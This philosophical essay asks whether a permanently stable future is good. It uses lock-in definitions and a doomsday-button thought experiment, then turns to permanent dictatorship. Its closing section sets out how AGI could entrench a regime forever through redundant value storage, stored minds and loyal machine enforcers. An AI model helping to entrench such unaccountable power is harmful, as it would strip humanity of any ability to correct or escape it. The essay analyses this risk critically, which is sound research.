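# Is a permanently stable future desirable? Lock-in and the doomsday button

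## What lock-in is, and the claim that stability makes a future good

Lock-in is a situation in which some feature of the world is very likely to stay as it is for an extremely long time. This can be almost any feature, such as a moral code, a form of government, a keyboard layout or the absence of people. Confucianism is an example on a modest scale. The video channel A Happier World traces it to China's Warring States era, when many philosophies competed and Kong Fuzi taught respect for parents and obedience to authority. His school eventually won out, and Chinese dynasties embraced it until 1912.

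The philosopher William MacAskill uses the same history in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes the book's comparison of history to molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot and becomes much harder to change once it sets. On MacAskill's account, Chinese culture had set by the time of the Song dynasty, and ideological change was still possible but far more difficult. One of Schliesser's criticisms of the book is that MacAskill never offers a measure of how plastic a society is. That is a fair worry about the whole subject, because without some measure it is hard to tell a society that has set from one that is merely slow to change.

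Two thousand years is also short compared with the millions or sometimes trillions of years that writers on lock-in usually consider. When people think about spans that long, they start to focus on what will last more than on any other question about the future, and they can be tempted to treat lasting as the goal. Whether stability could be enough to make a future good depends partly on what stability is, and the main writers on lock-in define it differently.

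### Rival definitions

Lukas Finnveden, who researches risks from advanced AI, has the broadest definition. In an interview with the newsletter Future Matters, he describes lock-in as "predictable stability", meaning that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. A dictator's belief that his regime will last forever does not make it locked in, so Finnveden judges the probability by what a highly informed, reasonable observer would believe. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, but who still treats things like the weather as random.

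This definition covers laws, religions and extinction. It applies whether or not anyone chose the outcome or could reverse it. Finnveden differs on reversibility from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) reserves the term for aspects of the future that are almost impossible to change. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Value lock-in* is stricter, requiring that the values "can no longer be altered". Finnveden objects that calling a change impossible requires saying for whom it is impossible. Suppose that people build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning machines that can do almost all tasks at least as well as people) and give it a lasting desire to uphold one constitution. The machines could repeal the constitution but never will. This clearly counts as lock-in under Finnveden's definition, but it is unclear whether it does under Ord's.

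Finnveden and colleagues formally define an event as locking in a feature of the world if the feature's long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. Their examples include human extinction and a future in which many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions, so that no one can ever again coordinate them all. In the second case nobody rules and much keeps changing, but some possibilities are permanently lost. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze someone's current best guess from the settled views of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to hear a new argument. The two may look the same to a forecaster, though most people would care a great deal which of them they got.

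MacAskill's main concern is value lock-in, which is narrower. The research group Formation Research summarises his book as saying that value lock-in happens when a single ideology or value system, or a set of them, takes control of an area or the whole world and persists for an extremely long time. This definition excludes keyboards, and also extinction, since a world without people has no ideology in control. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complains that it also mixes two processes. An immortal power might take over and forbid deviation, or competition among many parties might continue until the fittest values have crowded out the rest. The results could look similar, but only the first process involves someone deciding which values last. Hanson also points out that firms, cities and nations can survive more or less indefinitely while their values change greatly.

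*Value lock-in notes* (2021), by Jess Riedel, a physicist and one of Finnveden's co-authors, considers whether a stable, goal-directed AGI could fix its values permanently. According to Formation Research, Riedel considers values locked in when there is an AGI "singleton" whose values do not change over time. The lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originates on Earth. The term singleton comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Besides a dictatorship, a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone follows and helps to enforce. Riedel's definition still excludes some stable futures, such as an empty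 planet, or two great powers with unchanging values that face each other across a fixed border for a billion years.

Lamerton's paper for Formation Research gives the most literal definition. A feature *x* is locked in if it remains constant from *t*₁ to *t*₂, where *t*₂ is much later than *t*₁. Nothing is perfectly constant, so Lamerton adds error bounds, the range within which people would still call the feature fundamentally the same. The Pyramids of Giza, for example, have lost or shifted some of their material over roughly 4,500 years but are still the pyramids. The bounds vary from study to study, and the feature has to be measurable, if only through a proxy. This partly answers Schliesser's complaint, but it makes the verdict depend on a choice by the person measuring. An economy whose output swings forever between 80 and 120 is locked in if the bounds are 25 either side of 100, but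 not if they are 5. Unlike Finnveden's definition, Lamerton's considers only what happened, not how likely it was, so a feature that survived by luck counts as much as one that nothing could have dislodged.

MacAskill has since moved away from the term. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he criticises both of the obvious definitions. Defining lock-in as a state that society cannot escape leaves out cases where rulers could change course but won't. If lock-in is instead a state that persists, the definition depends on how strictly one reads "persists", and a strict reading excludes a society trapped in endless cycles of boom and bust. He prefers to speak of path-dependence, which means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. His example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant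 power after superintelligent AI arrives. In either case the system of government might change dramatically, so that no particular regime persists, but the long-run future could still be better or worse depending on which country was dominant first. Path-dependence comes in degrees, and MacAskill sees no sharp threshold at which a large amount of it becomes lock-in. Much of it never becomes lock-in, because the effects of a historical accident can last a century and then fade.

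### Four things that stability can mean

These disagreements are easier to follow once four properties come apart that ordinary talk of stability runs together.

Something can last a long time without being able to resist shocks. A house of cards in a sealed room may stand for decades, but the first person to open the door will knock it down. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution's resistance is always to something in particular. A constitution might withstand invasion, famine and rebellion but still be changed by a vote, if its designers allowed that one way of changing it. Whether its stability is good depends on which ways of changing it are possible.

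Irreversibility is also distinct from stability. A change is irreversible if no means available afterwards can undo it. Confucian government was long-lived and resilient, but it was reversible, since it ended in 1912. A change can also be irreversible without leading to a stable state. No one can go back to being a child, for example, but adolescence does not last. Similarly, a civilisation might go through one irreversible change after another for a million years without ever becoming stable.

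Stability could also mean staying the same in every detail, but almost nothing does. This is why Lamerton uses error bounds and why MacAskill worries about booms and busts. Even after human extinction, the continents would keep drifting. When someone calls a future permanently stable, it makes sense to ask which feature stays the same and how much the rest may vary. For example, a society could be locked in to a ban on slavery while its art, science and customs change every generation.

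### Absorbing states

In probability theory, the extreme case of lock-in is called an absorbing state. Once a system enters it, the probability of leaving is zero, rather than merely small.

Suppose a state has a constant chance *q* of ending in any given century, and let *T* be its average duration in centuries. The state lasts through the present century, and with probability 1 − *q* it survives into the next, when its expected remaining duration is again *T*. So *T* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*T*, which gives *T* = 1/*q*. If *q* is 0.01, the state lasts 100 centuries on average, or ten thousand years. If *q* is zero, the equation has no finite solution and the state lasts forever.

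| Chance of ending, per century (*q*) | Average duration | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 years | effectively nil |
| 0.0001 | 1 million years | about 37% |
| 0.0000000001 | 1 trillion years | about 99.9999% |
| 0 | forever | 100% |

A state that lasts a million years on average has a little over one chance in three of lasting that long, because a few very long runs pull the average up. Unless *q* is exactly 0, the state will eventually end with probability 1, however small *q* is.

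Real institutions would not have a constant *q*. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could secure itself for a few decades, use that time to secure itself for a few hundred years, and continue from there. If *q* starts at 0.01 and halves every century, the chances of collapse add up to a small total, and the institution has about a 98% chance of never ending, even though *q* never reaches zero. So an institution can come very close to permanence without a strictly absorbing state if its risk of collapse shrinks fast enough.

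The same arithmetic applies to entering a permanent state. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that lock-in is possible even though history has always been in flux, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. If a civilisation has a constant 1% chance per century of entering some permanent state, it has a 63% chance of being in one after 100 centuries and a better than 99.99% chance after 1,000. These figures depend on the chance staying constant. If it halved every century, the civilisation would probably never enter a permanent state. But *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a world in which such states had become permanently very unlikely would still have stabilised in some respect.

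If that is right, a future with no permanent features may not be possible, but this doesn't determine which features become permanent.

### The sufficiency claim and two weaker ones

The claim under test, which we can call the sufficiency claim, is that *there is some degree of stability such that every possible future with at least that much stability is good.* "Good" means good on the whole, so that someone choosing on behalf of everyone affected would have reason to aim at it. A defender of the claim may set the degree as high as they like, up to *q* = 0, and may pick whichever of the four properties suits them best.

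Two other claims are similar to the claim that stability makes a future good, but neither implies it. The first is that a good future needs at least a certain degree of stability. Finnveden and colleagues lean towards this view when they suggest that some stability may be needed to keep bad values from eventually becoming permanent. Hanson quotes a similar idea from MacAskill, the "lock-in paradox", that some institutions and ideas have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. The second claim is that stability adds to the value of a good future, so if two good futures are otherwise alike, the more secure one is better.

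Hardly anyone claims outright that stability is enough to make a future good. Those who have thought most about lock-in tend to deny it in passing. MacAskill writes, in the passage Schliesser quotes, that the glass may set into a shape that is "beautiful or deformed". Bostrom allows that a singleton might be perpetually stable and says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. Lamerton sorts lock-ins into positive, neutral and negative, and is wary of the positive ones because later generations may find what we favour today parochial.

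People assume that stability makes a future good when they rank civilisations by how long they survived, or call a policy a success because it is sustainable. They go from "this can continue" to "this should continue" without acknowledging the step. A plantation worked by slaves can be sustainable in the literal sense, with healthy soil and steady yields for centuries, and someone who objects to the slavery can accept that it is.

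A simple piece of accounting shows what such measures leave out. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, split the value of any feature of the world into its significance, meaning its average value per unit of time, and its persistence, meaning how long it lasts. In one version of the framework, total value is just the product of the two:

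*V* = significance × persistence

Three hypothetical futures show how duration can be a poor guide to value. The first lasts 1,000 centuries at a value of 5 per century, for a total of 5,000. The second lasts 10,000 centuries at 0.1 per century, for a total of 1,000. The third also lasts 10,000 centuries, but at minus 1 per century, for a total of minus 10,000. Ranking them by duration alone puts the second and third in a tie for first place and the best future last. Duration ranks futures correctly only if they all have the same positive value per century, and whether they do is most of what we want to know. MacAskill and colleagues explicitly say that a feature can be a source of disvalue. One of their examples is a headache, which is worse if it is permanent than if it is brief.

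On this accounting, the third claim, that stability adds value, holds for good futures, because a longer run of something good is worth more. It doesn't hold for every future, since a headache is worse the longer it lasts. The framework assumes that value adds up over time, and people who think that how a future unfolds matters more than how long it lasts will reject that assumption. But they are unlikely to want to use duration as their measure either.

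A more careful view related to the sufficiency claim appears in debates about which risks to work on. MacAskill describes it and argues against it in an essay for Forethought. On this view, the effects of most actions fade over long enough periods and extinction is the great exception, so people who care about the far future should concentrate on survival rather than on improving the quality of that future. The view assumes that future civilisation has positive expected value, which is a weaker claim than that every lasting future is good. If nine lasting futures in ten are worth 10 and the tenth is worth minus 20, the expected value is 7, so survival is a good bet even though one of the ten is dreadful. That reasoning is sound, but people make a mistake if they then define success as survival and stop asking whether they are in the tenth future.

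### What a counterexample can and cannot do

The sufficiency claim covers every possible future above some level of stability, so a single completely stable future that is not good refutes it. That future does not have to be likely, or even practicable, because the claim has no exception for unlikely futures. A defender can limit the claim to futures that humanity might realistically get. A counterexample to this more modest claim must also be realistic, so the argument becomes partly about technology and politics.

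A defender of the claim that stability makes a future good has two legitimate replies to a case that seems stable but bad. One is to deny that the case is really stable. A tyranny that looks permanent may eventually collapse from within, in which case we can't use it to judge permanent tyrannies. But if the defender ends up refusing to call anything stable unless it is also good, the claim becomes true by definition and gives no one a reason to want stability. The other reply is to accept that the case is stable and argue that it is good. Some people say this about an empty world, because they think only suffering counts and an empty world has none.

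A successful counterexample shows that stability is not enough to make a future good, but it does not refute either of the weaker claims, that stability is necessary and that it adds value. Similarly, fuel alone will not get a car to the coast, but the car still needs it. Examples of terrible permanent futures, however many, are therefore no evidence on either weaker claim. Refuting the claim that stability is necessary would require a good future in which nothing is secure. Refuting the claim that stability adds value would require two good futures that differ only in stability, where the more stable one is no better.

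People usually defend a claim against a counterexample by adding a condition. If a button kills everyone on a planet, the lifeless planet is perfectly stable but not good, so the defender now says that a future is good if it is stable and has people in it. If those people turn out to live under a tyrant, the defender adds that they must also be free. Each condition may be reasonable, but each one requires the future to contain something other than stability.

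## The doomsday button: a perfectly stable world with nobody in it

Suppose pressing a button would end all life on Earth instantly, painlessly and without warning, and life could never start again. The lifeless world would be an absorbing state, with zero chance of ending in any century, so no constitution or dictatorship could be more secure. If stability were enough to make a future good, this future would be good.

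Set out in steps, the argument against the sufficiency claim is this:

1. If the sufficiency claim is true, there is some degree of stability such that every future with at least that much is good.
2. The lifeless world after the button is as stable as any future can be.
3. So if the sufficiency claim is true, the lifeless world is good, and it would be right to press the button.
4. The lifeless world is not good, and it would not be right to press the button.
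5. So the sufficiency claim is false.

Step 4 makes one point about the world and another about the act, but the argument needs only the point about the world. Relying on that alone is safer, because the link between good outcomes and right acts is controversial. A surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five others may produce a better outcome, but most people still think the surgeon acts wrongly. "Not good" is also weaker than "bad", so the lifeless world is enough to refute the claim even if it is merely neutral, with nothing in it to welcome or regret.

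One might also doubt step 2. As Knutsson notes in *The world destruction argument* (2019), beings that suffer could evolve again even if every sentient being on Earth died. The philosopher Roger Crisp avoids this problem in *Pessimism about the Future* by imagining a huge asteroid that destroys all sentient life on impact and releases gases that prevent it from ever evolving again. We can stipulate that the button does the same, and that no visitors from other planets will resettle the Earth. The absence of life then stays constant, however much the rocks and the weather change.

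Whether anyone could build such a button matters only if the defender limits the claim to realistic futures. Bergström (1978), in *The consequences of pessimism*, cites an estimate that the nuclear stockpile of the early 1970s could kill humanity 50,000 times over. Knutsson, however, thinks that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and that even with pathogens it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone. But a realistic version of the case doesn't need to be instant or painless, because any extinction that lasts hundreds of millions of years is very stable by the standards people apply to institutions.

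### Where the argument comes from

The argument has no standard source. Philosophers have discussed similar weapons and buttons for about seventy years, but generally to test theories about suffering rather than claims about stability.

Knutsson traces the idea to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius in 1955, the year of his *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues"). In a passage that Knutsson (2016) translates, Hedenius says he cannot see how any amount of beauty, or the happiness of other people, could counterbalance the worst things in life, such as a child being slowly tormented to death. If nothing can, then human existence is bad on the whole no matter how well most people live, and it seems that someone who could end it painlessly should do so. Hedenius raised this as a problem for his own view. In a 1964 book, which Bergström quotes, he calls the consequence insane, refuses to give up the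 principle that leads to it, and admits that none of his proposed solutions fully convinces him.

One of those ways out comes closer to the subject of lock-in than anything else in this literature. Hedenius pointed out that people in other eras may judge the value of life differently, and that we have no right to do something that would make our own judgment "the definitive one". He therefore counted permanence as a reason against extermination. Bergström replies that Hedenius's pessimism was a timeless verdict on human life, and that if it is correct, anyone who disagrees is wrong, whichever era they live in. That follows, but only if the verdict is correct. Someone who thinks pessimism is probably right but could be persuaded otherwise still has a reason to wait.

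The first English version is by R. N. (Ninian) Smart, later a prominent scholar of religion. *Negative Utilitarianism* (Smart 1958) responds to Karl Popper, who had suggested replacing the aim of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Negative utilitarianism makes reducing suffering the only aim. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought this was plainly wicked, and he called the ruler a "benevolent world-exploder". People often credit the argument to his brother, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, which is understandable because he endorsed it in 1973 and used the same phrase in 1989.

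Smart also considers whether Popper could escape the objection by appealing to another of his principles, which forbids tyranny. Smart answers that we oppose even a kindly tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, but there is no long run after the world has exploded. The lifeless world passes the test because nothing can go wrong in it, and anyone who ranked futures only by how little could go wrong in them would have to put it first.

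Smart argued against a theory about what has value, whereas the argument here is against a claim about stability, so different replies work against each. Smart needs his readers to agree that the destroyed world is worse than ours, which a convinced negative utilitarian denies. Knutsson argues that the same kind of case is also a problem for ordinary utilitarians, who count happiness as well as suffering. Their theory implies that it would be right to painlessly kill everyone in a paradise with no suffering if they could be replaced with beings who are slightly happier in total. Knutsson concludes that world destruction gives us no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism to the negative kind. He may well be correct, but the argument against stability does not depend on which theory is better.

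### Duration and sign

The formula from the previous section, in which a future's total value is its value per century times the number of centuries it lasts, explains why stability doesn't help the lifeless world. Here are three futures that differ only in their value per century:

| Value per century | Total over 10,000 centuries | Total over 20,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +10,000 | +20,000 |
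| −1 | −10,000 | −20,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

How long a state of the world lasts affects the size of its total value, but not whether that total is positive or negative. The lifeless world belongs in the bottom row because there is nobody in it for whom anything could go well or badly. Its total value is 0 however long it lasts, so making it permanent adds nothing.

Some people would put a different number in the bottom row. *Pessimism about the Future* mentions that natural beauty might be valuable apart from anyone's well-being. If an empty planet with mountains and sunsets is worth even +0.001 per century, its total value will eventually be large, and the defender of stability seems to be right about this case. But that value comes from the planet's beauty, not its stability, since the button could just as easily have left an equally lasting ball of grey slag.

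The formula also requires the value per century to stay constant. If a civilisation is worth +1 per century for its first 100 centuries and −1 per century after that, its total value is positive until century 200 and negative afterwards, so lasting longer changes the sign. But the sign changes because the quality of life changed, which stability would have prevented.

The value of pressing the button depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the future would have been worth +1 per century for 10,000 centuries, pressing the button loses 10,000, and if it would have been worth −1 per century, pressing gains 10,000. The world after the button is equally stable in both cases. Disagreements about whether to press it are therefore often about the value of the future it would prevent.

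Bergström saw that the past doesn't affect this comparison. Suppose human history so far has a total value of minus 5,000 and the rest of it would be worth plus 1,000. The whole would then be worth minus 4,000, which a pessimist could fairly call bad, but ending it now would leave the total at minus 5,000. So even if life is bad as a whole, it doesn't follow that we should cut it short. Bergström adds that even a bad forecast isn't enough to justify extermination, because if we could make the future good, we should do that instead.

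### Requiring people

Requiring that a stable future also have people in it does not seem enough to make it good. Suppose the button spares one person, whom machines keep alive in a dreamless sleep forever. This world meets the requirement but seems no better than the empty one. A defender of stability could require that the people be awake, but they might all be in pain. The defender would then have to require lives worth living, and the quality of those lives would decide whether the future is good.

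In *Apocalypse Now?*, BLTC Research, a group that wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, defends that aim with a similar argument. It points out that the easiest way to end chronic pain would be to kill the patients, but nobody thinks this discredits pain research, because researchers accept limits such as not killing people. Someone who values stability can accept the same limits and still value it, but they can't also claim that stability is enough to make a future desirable, because the limits are extra conditions.

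### Accepting that the empty world is best

Others would reject step 4 and say the lifeless world is good, or at least better than any future we are likely to get.

The strongest version of this view is that no world could be better than an empty one. Knutsson attributes it to the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who holds that what matters is having no unsatisfied preferences. It also follows from negative utilitarianism, because an empty world contains no suffering and no world can contain less. This implies that an empty world would be better than a paradise with one mild headache, however many happy people lived there, which many people find hard to accept.

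Knutsson tries to make this less strange by denying that life contains anything positive to weigh against suffering. In his 2019 paper he reports that he cannot find any experience of his own that was above neutral, and that even at his major accomplishments he mainly felt relief. If the best a life can be is free of problems, the value per century can never rise above 0, and no world can be better than the lifeless one. Knutsson admits that other people describe their experiences differently, and he thinks the disagreement may come down to fundamental judgments about what to call positive. That leaves people who do seem to remember experiences above neutral with little reason to change their minds.

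Even on this view, the lifeless world is only tied for best with a world full of people whose lives contain no trouble at all, since neither contains anything bad. A negative utilitarian who could choose either would have no principled reason to prefer the empty one.

Crisp's view in *Pessimism about the Future* is weaker and harder to dismiss. He allows that pleasure, friendship and knowledge are good, but thinks it is reasonable to hold that no amount of them can make up for one hour of torture by electric shock. If so, any long future will almost certainly contain suffering that its good parts can't outweigh, and it would be better if the asteroid hit.

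Crisp discusses two objections. The first starts with an hour of pain from a hangnail, which everyone agrees enough good could outweigh, and makes the pain slightly worse at each step until it becomes torture. If torture can't be outweighed, then at some step a tiny increase in pain seems to make an infinite difference. Crisp answers that we can know that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing which hair made the difference. The second objection spreads the hour of torture over a very long and happy life as 3,600 separate seconds. Choosing immediate death over that life looks like a mistake. Crisp replies that someone who chooses the life may be failing to add up the seconds. He also says that part of what makes torture so bad is the dread of the next few minutes, which we can grasp only by imagining a stretch of time. The point about dread seems right, but it also suggests that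 scattered seconds of pain are less bad than a continuous hour, which concedes something to the objector.

Crisp also suspects that some of our reluctance to let the asteroid hit comes from a bias towards whatever already exists. To test this, he asks us to imagine that no world exists yet, and that we could prevent the creation of one with many billions of excruciating lives and many billions of excellent ones. Some people who would deflect the asteroid might hesitate to let that world begin. In a 2021 article for the *New Statesman*, Crisp uses the philosopher C. I. Lewis's suggestion that we judge an outcome by imagining that we go through all the experiences in it. Crisp says he would not be eager to live through every pleasure and pain still to come.

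He concludes from this that pessimism is about as reasonable as optimism, not that it is true. He also thinks we should consider the value of extinction more carefully, because it *might* be good. Optimists haven't settled the question either. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

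So step 4 is open to dispute. But suppose Knutsson or Crisp is right and the lifeless world is the best we can hope for. It is the best because it contains no suffering, and its permanence matters only because it keeps suffering from coming back. On the same view, a world of endless torture would be worse the more stable it was, so a negative utilitarian has to reject the sufficiency claim too. The claim also fails if good things count as well as suffering, because the lifeless world is stable but has nothing good in it.

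These views also give people little reason to look for a real button. Knutsson says that one should not use or advocate violence, and his 2019 paper lists practical reasons why killing everyone might fail to reduce suffering. If only humans died, for example, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which have short and painful lives, and nobody left to help them. Another civilisation might also spread through space and cause more suffering than we would have.

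### Blaming the killing

When people first hear about the button, they tend to react to the killing. Pressing it would be the largest mass murder in history, and we may mistake our horror at that for a judgment about the world that follows. Knutsson makes a similar point about the traditional argument against negative utilitarianism, which gets much of its force from talk of violence and makes the negative utilitarian sound like a dangerous fanatic.

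Philosophers who write about extinction distinguish *going extinct*, the process by which the last people die, from *being extinct*, the state of the world afterwards. A nuclear war and a worldwide decision to have no children would be very different ways of going extinct, but they could lead to the same state.

Some philosophers think extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about, because once everyone is dead there is nobody left to harm. Others think being extinct is a further loss, because it rules out all the happiness, art and discovery that later generations would have had. R. N. Smart was somewhat drawn to this second view. He suggests in a footnote to *Negative Utilitarianism* that consciousness may be so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, although he found the metaphysics of the idea odd.

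A defender of stability could argue that only the process matters, so pressing the button is wrong because it kills people, but nothing is wrong with the stable world it leads to. But with nobody in that world for anything to matter to, nothing about it is good either. Its value is 0, whereas the sufficiency claim is that a future as stable as this one is *good*. So the argument works on both views of extinction. Still, the wrongness of pressing the button is poor evidence about the resulting world, so it is better to leave the act out of step 4.

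### Changing the button

Another way to find out what drives the verdict is to change one feature of the case at a time.

To set aside the objection to killing, we can imagine that everyone on Earth, after long thought and without pressure, agrees to press the button. In real life they wouldn't. Bergström expects that a worldwide vote would go heavily against extermination, although he doesn't think this would settle the matter if every life really were bad for the person living it. Animals and small children can't consent, so we also have to imagine that the only beings left are adults who can. Their consent makes a large moral difference to the act, and some people would no longer call it wrong, but the value of the world afterwards is still 0. We might respect their decision, but it would be strange to praise them for achieving a secure future.

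Warburton's *Everyday philosophy* discusses a related example, which the philosopher Samuel Scheffler takes from a P. D. James novel in which humanity becomes infertile. Everyone alive has a normal lifespan and no one kills anyone, but we would still care that there would be no more generations. Scheffler thinks many of the things we do would lose their point if we knew this was coming. The example is good evidence that people care about more than the killing, but weaker evidence that the empty world itself is bad. Much of the harm in the example falls on living people who know what is coming, whereas an instant button would leave nobody time to despair.

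Now suppose the button has a timer that restores everyone, exactly as they were, after ten centuries. Hedenius's worry about making one judgment definitive mostly disappears. If life would have been worth +1 per century, and the ten centuries are lost rather than postponed, the loss is 10 instead of 10,000. The temporary emptiness is a much smaller loss than the permanent one, although it is far less stable. For a pessimist who expects −1 per century, it is a much smaller gain. In both cases, permanence increases the size of the loss or gain.

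A common argument for caution also relies on the fact that a real button has no timer. If we don't know whether the future will be good, we can carry on for now and learn more, since humanity could always end itself later but could never bring itself back. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* objects that this reasoning fails in the worst cases, because people in a terrible future probably won't have the ability or motivation to reflect carefully and shut everything down. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on our descendants to correct a disaster, but it doesn't make the permanence of extinction an advantage. It shows that survival can also lead to permanent states, some of which may be worse than an empty world, as the next section discusses.

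Finally, suppose the button kills no one and instead freezes everybody forever in one happy moment. If freezing stops all activity, including in people's brains, then nobody experiences anything afterwards, and each century has the same value as a century of the empty world. If the happy feeling continues, someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter should give each century a positive value and conclude that the frozen world is very good.

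A defender of stability should like this version of the button best. But the same machine could have frozen everyone a few hours earlier, when they all had a toothache. The two frozen worlds would be equally stable, but after 10,000 centuries the happy one would be worth +10,000 and the painful one −10,000. Many people also doubt that an endless happy moment would be a good life for anyone. A later section covers whether sameness is bad for the people living in it.

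### Kahn's doomsday machine

The doomsday button is easy to confuse with the more famous "Doomsday Machine". Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, discussed the machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), and Stanley Kubrick satirized it in *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). BLTC Research describes it as a computer connected to a stockpile of hydrogen bombs. If the computer receives a signal that a rival superpower is about to attack, it sets off all the bombs and covers the Earth in lethal fallout.

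Kahn's machine is meant never to go off. Each side knows that an attack would destroy everyone, including the attacker, so neither side attacks. The machine is supposed to produce a stable peace between living people, and the lifeless world is only the threat that keeps the peace. Someone could therefore want the machine for its stabilising effect while agreeing that an empty planet would be a disaster.

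But a more stable peace can still be a worse bet. Suppose that without the machine there is a 10% chance of nuclear war in any century, and that enough people survive each war to rebuild. The machine cuts the chance to 1%, but any war that does happen kills everyone. Peace now lasts ten times as long on average, but the chance that the machine will have killed everyone within 100 centuries is about 63%. These figures are invented, and a machine whose threat never failed would come out much better. Whether such a machine is worth having depends on how often the threat fails and what happens when it does.

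Kahn himself rejected the machine for a similar reason. He thought it came close to an ideal deterrent on paper, because it would be terrifying and certain to respond. But he objected that nobody could control it. If deterrence failed, the machine would automatically kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to intervene.

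## A dictatorship that can never fall

Suppose one ruler controls the whole world. Most people live in fear, the secret police jail or kill anyone who complains, and nothing can ever end the regime, not even an invasion, a revolt or the ruler's death. Unlike the world after the doomsday button, this one has billions of people in it, so it meets the first condition a defender of stability is likely to add, but hardly anyone would call it good.

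A defender can reply that no such regime is possible. Tyrannies have tended to collapse, and perhaps cruelty itself makes a society unstable. If so, a perfectly stable society could never be very cruel. Whether that is true depends on what brought down past regimes and whether the same things would bring down a future one.

### Why past regimes ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers governments that try to control the whole of people's lives. He estimates that they killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but says that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to keep power. The main purpose of the brutality, he argues, was to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. A regime could therefore be much milder than Stalin's if it wanted only to survive, or far crueller than survival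 requires if it had grander aims.

In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao's death. He then asks whether the regimes' short lives were inherent or accidental. If accidental, future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes. Caplan thinks that managing succession is the key to a long-lived regime, but that rivalry with freer countries makes this hard. To keep up with its rivals, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders see the outside world, and what they see may destroy their faith in the system.

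*AGI and Lock-in* gives a longer list of overlapping causes. One is foreign intervention. The Allies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Social and technological change can also undermine a government. For example, agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favored hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism.

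Rebels sometimes win because the army or police join them or stand aside, and sometimes they win even though the army stays loyal. A ruler who wants to be safe from revolt has to prevent both.

The last cause is the ageing and death of rulers, and the evidence on how much it matters is mixed. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be true, because most dictators lose power well before old age would kill them, while Stalin and Mao survived every other threat and ruled until they died.

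Rulers have tried to avoid death. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, mentions Chinese emperors who took elixirs that probably contained lead, and Kim Il-Sung, who received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in public money on life extension, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

### How machines could remove each cause

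Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to remove all of these causes, even if it were only about as capable as humans.

| Cause of past collapse | What could remove it | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | A world government, or an overwhelming military lead | No rival can catch up |
| Ageing and death | Machines that don't age, or medicine that stops ageing | Their goals don't change |
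| New technology and ideas | Inventing everything important, or banning further progress | The regime can enforce the ban |
| Revolt | Machine soldiers, police and workers | The machines stay loyal |

The argument starts with storage, because a regime that wants its values to last needs a record that doesn't decay. Suppose it stores a yes-or-no instruction on several computers, and each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in any year, independently of the others. Every year the computers rewrite any copies that differ from the majority. With three copies, the chance that most of them go wrong in a given year is about 0.03%. With eleven, the chance that this ever happens in a million years is less than one in 2,000. Each further pair of copies cuts the risk by a factor of more than 25, so adding eighteen copies would make it over a trillion times smaller.

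Some methods of error correction are more efficient than plain copying, but they also rely on errors being largely independent. A meteorite that hits a computer, however, damages everything on it at once. The regime would therefore keep its copies far apart, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

However, a perfect copy of a text doesn't settle how to apply it. We still have the Bible, but we can't ask the people who wrote it about gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could store minds instead, either copies of human brains running on computers or AGIs that had spent a long time learning what the founders wanted. Whenever a new question came up, officials could start one of these minds and ask it.

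The regime would then have to carry out those values. Today a dictator has to rely on people who also care about their families, their careers and staying alive. Machines might pursue the regime's goals more single-mindedly, but only if someone can solve the *alignment problem*, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody has solved it. They think a dominant regime would face an easier version, because it could do without superhuman machines and could ban rival systems. That would let it use slow and expensive safety methods that a company facing competition couldn't use. It could also accept machines that only roughly shared its values, since human heirs wouldn't share them any more closely.

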